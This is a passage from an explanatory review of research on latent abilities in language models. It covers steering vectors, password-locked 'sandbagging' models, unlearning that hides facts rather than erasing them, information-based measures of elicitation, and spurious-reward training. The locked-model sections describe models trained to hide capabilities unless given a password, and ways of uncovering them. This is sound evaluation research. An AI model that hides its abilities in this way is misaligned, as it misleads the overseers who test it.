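Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. Adding either that vector or the reasoning model's own vector to the base model had no such effect. The base model's vector did not directly make the word "wait" more likely, so its effect on the reasoning model must have depended on how the later layers processed it.

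Ward and colleagues suggest that base models may have latent reasoning capabilities that fine-tuning brings out. Their experiment more directly supports the narrower claim that the base model represents something that fine-tuning later connects to backtracking. The base model may be like a house with a smoke detector and a sprinkler but no wire between them. The house needs only a small addition to put out fires automatically, but it can't do so until someone installs the wire.

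The result doesn't show that Llama is unable to backtrack, because another vector or prompt might work. The direction also only partly explains the reasoning model's backtracking, since it is often present when no backtracking follows, and backtracking sometimes happens without it.

### Being able to check and knowing when to check

A complete mechanism is of little use to a model that never applies it at the right moment. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model must count the pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 that satisfy $12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$. The solutions form two families, of 51 and 67 pairs, but both include (0, 0), so the answer is 117 rather than 118. Qwen3-4B's base model never answered 117 in 16 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model got it right 15 times.

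Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the trained model's token. In one solution, after the text reached 51 + 67 = 118, the base model's most likely next token began a new heading, while the trained model's was "Wait". The solution continued with a check for overlap between the two families, which revealed the shared pair and led to the right answer. The base model wrote most of the check, which suggests that it could do the check but didn't start it.

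On 120 AIME problems, borrowing about 4% of tokens in this way raised the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports a similar result, and also reports that putting a small share of the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions removed the trained model's advantage.

Although the trained model differs from the base model at so few points, it had learned more than simple rules could reproduce. When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" whenever the base model began a heading just after a formula, accuracy fell to 4.5%. Knowing when to check is a substantial part of being able to solve these problems.

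The base model's own uncertainty is a good guide to where the two models differ most, so the base model already has much of the information about where a decision matters. It lacks a good choice at those points, which means "when" is also not quite the right word for what is missing. Starting each solution with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised the base model's accuracy to 13.2%. Also using the base model's own most likely token at each point of disagreement raised this only to 14.7%. Venhoff's test with random categories supports this explanation, because the hybrid did much worse when steered at the right positions towards the wrong kind of step.

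Questioning an assumption at the right moment doesn't always lead the model to correct it. In a geometry problem, a borrowed "Wait" led the base model to question whether a rhombus's diagonals had to lie on the axes. They didn't have to, but the model kept the assumption and got the wrong answer.

### How much help the trained model gives

In all these hybrids, a trained model is present while the base model works on the problem. Tokens borrowed from the trained model can supply part of the solution. In one of Zhang's examples, the base model was about to write that a length was 0, and the trained model's token replaced the 0 with a 6.

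Venhoff's method gives less direct help, but the reasoning model still contributes in two ways. Its solutions determined what the vectors and the strength network learned. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors contain at most about 23,000 numbers, while the first layer of the strength network alone has nearly 800,000 weights. The reasoning model also reads the unfinished solution and selects the kind of step to take next. If it tends to select checking after a mistake, it helps the base model find errors that the base model can correct but might not have found alone.

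Venhoff and colleagues argue that a few vectors, applied occasionally, can't carry enough information to produce correct answers. They are probably right that the reasoning model isn't supplying the answers, since the vectors were fitted to categories of reasoning step. But three choices among ten categories can distinguish 1,000 cases, and a hint can help without containing the answer. The reasoning model gave still more help in the 2025 version, where it also scored several candidate continuations at each position, according to Nasvytis (2025) in *Reproducibility Report for ‘Base Models Know How to Reason’*. The 2026 version describes no such step.

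Other experiments do without the trained model. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning, with the model's weights frozen, matched full reinforcement learning on standard maths tests. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found that a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed over half of the gap to full training. The vector worked mostly by making "To" more likely as the first word, and supplying "To" without the vector gave about three-quarters of the same gain. The effect was weaker in a Llama model.

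These vectors are the same at every position, so nothing outside the model controls when they are used. They therefore provide better evidence than the hybrids provided that the frozen weights already contain much of what the task needs, including some of the timing. This still isn't proof, because the vectors were trained using rewards on many practice problems. Adding a constant vector to a layer is equivalent to giving that layer a new constant term, so the result is a new model under Harding and Sharadin's definition. Whether such a small addition could contain a new ability depends partly on how much information it can hold.

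*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes fine-tuning a base model on its own attempts, only at points where it was uncertain, and reports results as good as or better than those of full reinforcement learning. This method also needs no stronger model as a teacher, but it changes the base model's weights.

Steering can also recover a gain in score without recovering reasoning. When Du and colleagues steered their small Qwen chat model with the directions that reinforcement learning had strengthened most, its score rose from 5% to 19%, slightly above the trained model's. Most of the gain came from better-formatted answers, as it had in training. Ignoring format, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. They also identified directions that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 36% to 24%, but setting them to a chosen level in the base model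 gained only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. These directions stayed active throughout the trained model's solutions but faded during the base model's, so the trained model had apparently learned to sustain a computation that holding the directions at a fixed level could not reproduce.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test how much the reasoning model contributes by repeating Venhoff's experiment without it. They could fit the vectors to the base model's own correct solutions and train a small program to choose among the vectors using only the base model's activations. If this hybrid still recovered most of the gap, the base model would have to contain the mechanisms and much of the information about when to use them. If recovery fell sharply, the reasoning model had probably been supplying that information. Zhang and colleagues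 propose a narrower test of timing, which would keep only the borrowed words that prompt a check, such as "Wait", and compare them with a rule that inserts such words equally often.

Neither test would show whether high recovery means that a mechanism existed before training. To find out, researchers need a case where they know it didn't. They could invent an operation and confirm that the base model can't carry it out with any of a range of prompts. They would then teach it to a copy of the model, using a few worked examples followed by reinforcement learning, and build the hybrid with the original model. If the hybrid recovered most of the gain, the vectors or the trained copy must be able to supply a missing mechanism, and 76% recovery on ordinary maths would be weak evidence of what the base model already had. If it recovered almost nothing, Venhoff's inference would be much stronger.

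## Locked and erased abilities: tests where the right answer is known

In most disputes about latent ability, nobody knows what the model can do, so nobody can check whether steering, sampling, prompting or fine-tuning gave the right answer. Researchers can test these methods on models whose abilities they already know. They give a model an ability or a set of facts, train it not to show what it has learned, and see which methods reveal it. They also need models that never learned it, for comparison.

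### Abilities behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contains a password. They define a model as having a capability if it performs well under some reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt can't supply the capability itself, so a prompt for translating French words can ask for the work of a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary.

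For programming, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on answers from two sources. If the prompt contained the password, the answer came from a strong version of the same model. Otherwise it came from Pythia-1B, a much weaker model. The score with the password shows what the locked model can do, and the researchers tried to reach that score without the password. They did the same for competition maths, multiple-choice questions, and explaining what is wrong with code.

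Fine-tuning on good example answers worked best. On tasks with long answers, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. One example can't teach a model to program, so recovery after one example would be strong evidence that the ability already existed, even if nobody knew about the password.

Other methods failed to find abilities that were certainly there:

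- On the code explanations, training on reference answers left the model well short of its score with the password, however many it saw. Training on the strong model's own answers closed the gap.
- Examples from a weaker model, Llama-7B, raised the locked models above Llama-7B's level but often left them far below their own.
- Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability on programming and code explanations. It did worse on maths, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B and so produced hardly any correct solutions to reinforce.

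Fine-tuning on one category of problem also unlocked other categories, even when each had its own password. The examples must therefore have done more than teach the model to solve the problems they covered.

### Which methods find a locked ability

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several methods of bringing out hidden abilities in models. On multiple-choice questions, prompting and fine-tuning worked but steering failed, while only fine-tuning worked on programming. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), Le, Tan and Williams-King trace that steering failure to the kind of steering used. They set the model's activation along a chosen direction to the value it has when the password is present, instead of adding a vector.

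In one model, that value was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 60% of the way, then rose sharply. Setting the value to zero moves it only 29% of the way, which explains why doing so usually failed on this model.

Le and colleagues measured how much of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy each method recovered. They locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, then tested a harder kind of lock from *The Elicitation Game*.

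| Method | Eleven locked models | Harder lock |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 90% to 103% | at most 19% |
| Setting the activation to its unlocked value | 94% to 101% | −11% |
| Setting it to zero | 6% to 101% | at most 19% |
| Adding random noise | 0% to 3% | not reported |

With the password, the model with the harder lock scored within four percentage points of the original, so it still had the ability. A tester who didn't know the password would have seen several good methods fail and wrongly concluded that the ability was missing.

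The scoring method can also overstate recovery. On the model with the harder lock that Hofstätter and colleagues released, steering seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues scored only the probabilities of the answer letters, but 35% when they also required coherent text.

Le and colleagues took their target value from the unlocked state, which a tester facing an unknown model wouldn't have. *Activation Flow* (2026) instead uses 40 correctly answered questions and the locked model's own activations. On four-choice science questions, this raised the average accuracy of six locked models from 5% to 85%, compared with 88% for fine-tuning and 92% for the unlocked models.

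But these locks are easier to notice than an ordinary failure. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so a model that picks one of them and is right only 5% of the time must be using some information about which answers are correct. The models that imitate a weaker model are more realistic, since their mistakes look like those of a model that can't do the task.

### Facts that return without retraining

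When a model shows an ability after fine-tuning, the training may have taught the ability instead of revealing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, rule this out by testing a model on facts that the new training doesn't contain. They studied *unlearning*, which is training meant to erase something a model knows. One of their datasets lists twentieth-century events and the years they happened. They applied unlearning to all the events, retrained the model on 628 of them, and tested it on the other 157 with four-choice questions.

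Suppose a model appears to have forgotten that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980. Researchers retrain it on the first fact and then ask about both. A correct answer about Juan Carlos isn't evidence that the fact was still there, because the model could have learned it from the retraining. But the retraining didn't mention *Pac-Man*, and knowing when a king took the throne doesn't help a model work out when an arcade game came out. If the model answers questions like the one about *Pac-Man* much better than chance, the information must have been in its weights before the retraining.

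The argument can be made exact with *mutual information*, written $I$, which measures how much one thing tells you about another. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question outside the retraining set, $T$ the retraining facts, and $W$ the weights after unlearning. The retrained model's answer depends only on $T$, $W$ and chance, so it can carry no more information about $Y$ than

$$I(T,W;Y)=I(T;Y)+I(W;Y\mid T).$$

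If the facts are independent, the first term is zero, so any success beyond guessing must come from the second term, the information in the weights. For a retrained fact, $Y$ is part of $T$, so the first term alone can explain the success.

Deeb and Roger divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining by the original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, this ratio was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods, as long as the unlearning did little damage to the model's other knowledge. That is far above what guessing would produce. If the original model scored 80%, for example, a model that guessed and got 25% right would have a ratio of 31%.

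Historical dates aren't perfectly independent. A model that remembers that Franco died in 1975 might work out when Juan Carlos became king, even if that fact had been erased from its weights. Deeb and Roger therefore also fine-tuned models on invented people with random birth years, which can't be inferred from other facts. As a control, they took a model that had never seen these birth years, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. Its best score was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing, though picking the best of many runs tends to raise the score.

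Retraining recovered most of the birthdays after one unlearning method, but after the other two the ratio was below 35%, not far from what guessing would give. (An earlier version of the dataset repeated a few names by mistake, and with that version the test recovered much more.) Either those two methods erased the birthdays, or they hid them in a way that retraining didn't undo. Deeb and Roger accept that their test can't rule out the second possibility. If a model hid each fact separately, retraining on some of them might not release the others.

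To see how serious this problem is, researchers built a model that certainly still had the facts. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then hid those birthdays by changing only the second half, while training it to keep answering questions about other people's birthdays. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%. Retraining the model on some of the hidden birthdays raised its accuracy on the rest to 83%.

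Other studies find that erased facts return in similar ways. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrained a small Llama model on 10% or 30% of the facts it was supposed to have forgotten, and the model recovered many of the others. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that forgotten content tended to come back even after training on a separate, harmless dataset.

The test doesn't work for skills, as Deeb and Roger point out, because practice on some programming problems helps with others even if the model has no hidden skill. A model can also rediscover a method it no longer remembers. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) made models unlearn well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths, and then gave them problems that call for those algorithms. Without hints, 11 of the 12 algorithms in one group came back in at least one model, though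 not necessarily the same one. With fairly detailed hints, unlearned versions of one Qwen model produced a particular algorithm 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the original model. Because the unlearned versions did better than the original, they can't merely have been regaining its abilities. The return of an algorithm is therefore much weaker evidence that it was still stored than the return of a random birthday.

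### Facts that a model forgets by accident

Ordinary training can also hide facts without anyone intending it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people and then trained it on 20,000 new ones. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Retraining the model at that point on half of the original people restored nearly 100% accuracy on the other half. The same procedure still gave 96% at the end of the new training.

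Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, showed that old facts can partly return without any retraining on them. They used invented people again, but the new people shared no answers (such as home towns) with one group of the old people. Recall of that group collapsed, then partly recovered as the model kept training only on the new people. Since this training contained nothing about the old group, the recovered facts must have remained in the model through the collapse.

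Learning the new facts had moved the model's internal representations of the old ones in the same direction, towards the new answers. When Palit and colleagues subtracted this shared shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared. A slower loss remained, in which the representations of individual facts drifted from their original positions. Training didn't reverse this loss. They saw the same collapse and recovery in OLMo 2 1B, a model trained on real text, when the new facts were random. When the new facts were about real products, the old ones never recovered on their own, but removing one direction from each weight update restored most of them.

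Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a model on an invented grammar and then on sequences that used only some of its rules. The model soon stopped using the omitted rules in its output, but it could still interpret them in its input. After orders of magnitude more training, it lost that ability too. So a model can first lose access to stored knowledge and later lose the knowledge itself, and its output may look much the same in both states.

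### Models that never had the information

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically.

When both models then trained on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned the language much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned about as slowly as the English-only model. The formerly bilingual model's weights had therefore retained something about Korean that its outputs didn't reveal. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with multiplication and division.

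This is weaker evidence than the return of independent facts, because the final training did teach Korean. It shows that the model kept something useful for learning the language, but it may not show that the model could still use Korean. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also report that information left out of training is harder to add later than suppressed information is to restore. But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) warns that the speed of recovery depends partly on how a network's weights are arranged, so slow learning doesn't prove that the information is absent.

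Models without the information are also useful for checking whether tests of knowledge work. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) trained 30 models with a set of facts and 30 without it, then checked which measures of knowledge could distinguish the two groups. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compared 20 measures on groups of this kind, and its own measure, which uses the model's internal activations, separated them best.

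### Are natural failures like locks?

Ordinary models seem to store facts that they can't always recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first show and which band played their first show at that club.

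The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall about a quarter to a third. When models post-trained for reasoning could reason first, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. This suggests that reasoning mostly helped the models find stored facts. But a passage can also help a model guess, and no one has an independent record of what these models store.

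These failures mostly involved rare facts and reversed questions, unlike a trained response to a missing password. Greenblatt and colleagues list several reasons why naturally hidden abilities may be harder to bring out. A locked model follows a simple rule, while a natural failure may depend on the context in complicated ways. Their models had also practised the hidden task, which may have made good performance unusually easy to reach. When they built the lock into a small model from the start of its training, unlocking the model took two to four times as many examples.

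A method that works on one kind of lock may not work on another. Le and colleagues found that a steering direction taken from a model locked by its prompt recovered almost none of the ability when the lock came from fine-tuning.

The closest natural counterpart to a password is an opening like "Okay", which made Olmo work through its sums. In such cases a suitable input already produces the ability, and the tester only has to find it. Locked models are useful for estimating how often a method will miss abilities of this kind, but much less useful for cases like Qu's Qwen model, which could do each of two operations but never did one after the other. Nobody has shown that any prompt would have made it combine them, so there is no score "with the password" to compare with a method's results.

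## How much information it takes to bring an ability out

A single example was often enough to unlock a password-locked model. This was evidence of a hidden ability because a model that becomes good at a task after receiving very little information presumably already had most of what the task requires. The same reasoning applies to models without passwords. On this view, an ability is more latent the less information it takes to bring it out.

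Counting examples is a crude way to measure how much information it takes to bring an ability out, because some examples contain far more information than others. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit on average, while a worked solution of several hundred tokens may carry hundreds. Researchers have proposed two measures that are more exact. One is the total information a model absorbs during training, and the other is the length of the shortest program that gets the model to a given score.

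### Bits absorbed during training

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) measure how much information a model takes from its training examples that also helps it with new ones. They start from the model's *loss* on an example, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits.

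*Excess description length* (EDL) adds up how much worse the model was at each point in training than it was at the end:

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i-L_{\text{test}}\right).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on the $i$-th training label just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

Donoway and colleagues explain EDL with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of the untrained model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time, using the model's current predictions to shorten each message, and both train their copies on each answer. Bob ends up with the trained model although Alice never sent him any weights. EDL is the total length of her messages minus the length needed to send the same number of answers using the trained model.

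Suppose that two models are trained to classify film reviews as favourable or not. Both start by giving each answer a probability of 1/2, so the loss is 1 bit per label. Both end with a loss of 0.1 bits, so the excess starts at 0.9 bits. The first model's excess stays at 0.9 bits for the first four labels and is zero after that, so its EDL is $4\times0.9=3.6$ bits. The second model's excess falls evenly from 0.9 to 0 over 100 labels, so its EDL is about $100\times0.45=45$ bits. Both models start and end with the same loss, but the second needed more than twelve times as much information to get there.

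If the training labels are random, EDL is about zero however long training lasts, because memorising them does not help with new examples. Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall steadily as the training set grows when training brings out an existing ability. They expect it to rise at first when training teaches a new ability, since a model may need to be trained on several parts of a task before any of them helps much.

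The paper also describes experiments in which the model's prior learning was known. Teaching the model a related skill first, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol, lowered the measured information thresholds by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. A task that had looked like teaching then looked like elicitation. This is good evidence that the measure responds to what a model already knows.

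A single example can help a lot if the model only has to find out what the tester wants. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model could reasonably answer "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one example may show which is wanted. On average, a label cannot carry more information about the underlying rule than the label's own entropy (the average number of bits it contains), although Donoway and colleagues say it can. A single surprising label can exceed that average. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes", then a "yes" identifies the rule and supplies 10 bits. But the loss on that label is also 10 bits, so the measure already counts them.

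EDL depends on the training method as well as the model. If a lower learning rate made the first model in the film example need 40 labels instead of four, its EDL would be 36 bits, even though the starting model was the same. The model may also use some of the bits just to learn the format of the answers, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself.

### Training a handful of numbers

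*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to several families of models, on tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension. It reports that a few bits in a single example could often unlock much of a model's best performance, and that bringing out an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level.

Researchers can also limit the information directly by training only a few of a model's parameters. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them hold at most 1,600 bits. Picking the best 100 out of a billion, rather than choosing them at random, would add up to about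 30 bits of information for each one.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports bringing a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning. Those parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. It is hard to see how a method for solving word problems could fit into 208 bits, so nearly all of the method must have been in the other weights.

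The ability may still have been hard to reach, just as a short password can take a long time to guess. Reinforcement learning had to find the right values for those 13 numbers by trying them on practice problems, and the 208 bits measure only the result of that search.

Morris and colleagues suggest that training a few parameters may be enough to make a model write longer answers, which is known to help with mathematics. In that case the training would have led the model to use more computation, much as "Let's think step by step" did. They also found that larger models need fewer trained parameters, and that Qwen models generally need about a tenth as many as Llama models to reach the same performance.

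### The shortest program that reaches a score

A prompt, a set of examples and a change to the weights are hard to compare directly. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, compare them by treating each one as part of a program. They define *task complexity* as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a program with access to a model's weights $\theta$, it is

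$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length}(P):\text{score}(P,\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

The program might contain a prompt, some training examples with code to train on them, or a finished set of changes to the weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure any text by its length after compression with the model's own predictions, so text the model predicts well takes few bits.

Some of these programs are very short. Without adaptation, the three pre-trained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Most of those bits were ordinary Python. The prompting script takes 3,704 bits before any examples are added, and the script for training on examples takes 2,832, which leaves at most about 1,500 bits of information about the task.

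They then compared three versions of the smaller Olmo3-7B, with random, pre-trained and post-trained weights. With random weights, no program scored above 1.1% on GSM8K. This control shows that the prompts, examples and weight changes could not supply the ability by themselves. With the pre-trained weights, the best score was 67.6%, reached with a program of about 5 million bits. With the post-trained weights, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score.

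Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pre-training makes strong performance possible and that post-training makes it much easier to reach. But 5 million bits is 625 kilobytes, about the size of a novel in plain text, and could hold an arithmetic textbook, so a program of this size may well teach the model something.

The sharp drop after post-training has other possible causes. The post-training data included material from the GSM8K training set, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could partly explain the drop. Their pre-trained version also seems to come from the end of Olmo's first stage of training. If so, the comparison includes a middle stage, when Olmo saw the worked solutions that made "Okay" such an effective opening.

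### The same 29 examples in models of three sizes

Testing the same addition on different models, as Wang and colleagues did with "Okay", helps show how much of a gain depends on the model. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes such a test with 29 worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them recovered much of the reasoning performance researchers were looking for. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights improved or worsened only slightly after the same training, though they got better at predicting similar solutions.

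To check whether the larger model did better only because it had more weights to train, the researchers trained a small add-on to the 32B model with 0.03% as many trainable parameters, and still got substantial gains. They take the difference between the models as a sign that general reasoning abilities may already be partly latent in larger models.

The experiment doesn't rule out a second explanation, that larger models learn more from each example. A quick student who has never seen a method can learn it from 29 solutions when a slower one can't. The 29 solutions also may not be a small amount of information, since R1's solutions can be very long. If each had 5,000 tokens, and each token gave the model half a bit of information, together they would carry 72,500 bits.

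An invented operation would be a useful control here too. If the 32B model also learned the operation much faster than the smaller models did, its success with R1's solutions would be weaker evidence of a latent ability.

### Rewards that have nothing to do with the answer

Researchers can also try to remove all information from the training signal. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and 24.1 when they rewarded answers that matched a wrong one.

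Random rewards reinforce right and wrong solutions equally often, so they would be expected to have no effect on average. Shao and colleagues think the gain came from a detail of the training algorithm, GRPO, which stops raising a token's probability in an update once that probability has grown by a set proportion. If the proportion is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, but a token at 0.9 never does, because its limit would be 1.08. The algorithm can therefore reinforce whatever the model already does often. This model often wrote its reasoning as computer code, without running it, and random rewards raised the share of such answers from 65% to over 90%.

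If that fully explains the gain, training gave the model no information about the right answers and only made a useful behavior more common. The same rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, which suggests that the gain depended on something specific to Qwen.

Qwen may have already seen the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of these unfinished problems correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark newer than the model, Qwen's completions never matched the original text, and it answered 2% of the problems correctly.

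Wu and colleagues then generated long arithmetic expressions that could not have been in Qwen's training data. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy on these, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. They argue that random rewards on MATH-500 mostly helped Qwen recall problems and answers it had memorised, rather than bringing out a latent ability to solve such problems.

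Part of the gain also came from format. Qwen's official chat template greatly lowered the base model's score, and much of the apparent improvement from training only made up for that loss. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a later report by the *Spurious Rewards* team, found that one "spurious" prompt improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, with no training.

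Memorised test questions can't explain every such gain. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic word problems to test OLMo-2-7B at many points in its training. Early in pre-training, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of pre-training, the model scored 2.5%, and correct rewards raised that by an average of 79.5 points, but random rewards by only 4.3. Shortly afterwards, once OLMo had begun training on more carefully selected data, it scored 13.5%, and random rewards raised that by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%.

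The effect was erratic. Across the twelve versions they tested from that later stage, the average change under random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10. Still, two further experiments make it unlikely that the gains were just luck:

- Mao and colleagues trained the version from the end of pre-training and the slightly later one on exactly the same solutions with exactly the same random rewards. The later one gained more on average, whichever of the two had written the solutions.
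- They replaced the practice questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run ever scored above 23%.

Picking the best of 32 runs requires knowing the right answers, but it supplies at most 5 bits of information, and picking the best of the runs without the instruction gave no comparable gain. The instruction must have led the model to produce something that training could strengthen, perhaps its usual way of setting out a solution.

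The cause is still disputed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports gains from random rewards with training data that its authors believe Qwen had not seen. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, calls the question open and lists three rival explanations: the algorithm's bias, memorised tests and the strength of the starting model. It adds that Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025 problems, which are newer than the model.

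Mao and colleagues also found that two versions of OLMo both scored 3.5% before training. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run of one reached 8.5% and the best run of the other 55%. A low score is therefore weak evidence of how far a model is from a high one, which is the strongest reason for wanting a measure like EDL or task complexity.

### Why a small number of bits isn't proof

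Nobody can compute task complexity exactly, so researchers report the length of the shortest working program they have found. That length is an upper bound, as are the few-parameter results. A short program shows that the model needs little help, but a long one may mean only that nobody has found a shorter one, as with the password-locked models that took a few hundred examples to unlock.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also say they know of no principled cutoff at which a program becomes too long for the ability to count as latent, so they report the whole trade-off between length and score. This seems sensible, but it measures how much information was missing instead of settling whether the ability was already there.

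A small amount of missing information can still be everything that matters. A random ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits. If a model has never seen the number, those few bits teach it something entirely new. Vergara-Browne and colleagues can deal with this case, because they define the information a model contains about a task as the complexity of the task *without* the model minus its complexity *with* it:

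$$I(T_\delta;\theta)=C(T_\delta)-C(T_\delta\mid\theta).$$

The phone number takes about 33 bits with or without the model, so the model contributes nothing. For word problems the difference is presumably enormous, but measuring it requires the length of the shortest program that solves them without a language model, which nobody knows.

The subtraction is less reliable when a program can use a calculator. The 20-character (160-bit) Python program `print(eval(input()))` does any ordinary sum that someone types in. Such sums therefore have a low complexity even without a language model, and the subtraction gives the model no credit for them. But suppose a model turns a word problem into a sum, and a short line of code passes the sum to Python. Few programs could do this without the model, so the subtraction credits the model with the whole task, although Python did the arithmetic.

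The amount of information depends on what researchers count toward a program's length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues leave out Python's libraries because everyone who runs a language model uses them. They point out that someone could abuse this rule by putting an entire solution into a library and loading it with a single line. In theory, the choice of programming language changes any task's complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount could be far larger than the few thousand bits that separate one add-on from another.

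The number of bits also doesn't measure how much computation a program uses. A short program can play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to the end of the game. It would never finish in practice, but task complexity has no time limit, so perfect chess counts as a simple task. More realistically, raising the limit on an answer's length from 500 tokens to 32,000 adds two characters, or 16 bits, to a program and may let a model solve many more problems. Raising the number of attempts from 1 to 10,000 adds four characters.

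Mao and colleagues similarly note that a maths problem $X$ with one right answer $Y$ already determines that answer, so the conditional entropy $H(Y\mid X)$ is 0. Someone who knows the problem is missing no information about the answer, but still has to derive it. An add-on containing very few bits can do that derivation, which is the hard part.

If a model uses extra computation from its own weights by writing out longer working, a short program is still good evidence that the model could already solve the problem with that much working. But if Python or another outside program does the extra computation, we can't tell from the number of bits whether the ability was in the model or the outside program. A fairer comparison would fix the running time, remove outside tools, and give the same short program to a weaker model. If only the stronger model succeeded, the difference would have to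 come from its weights, either because they already contained most of the ability or because they made it quicker to learn.

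## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two test setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 to measure how well AI systems learn something unfamiliar. ARC Prize has since run the same models on it in two setups, and some models' scores differ by tens of percentage points between the two.

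Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and has to work out what these actions do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished.

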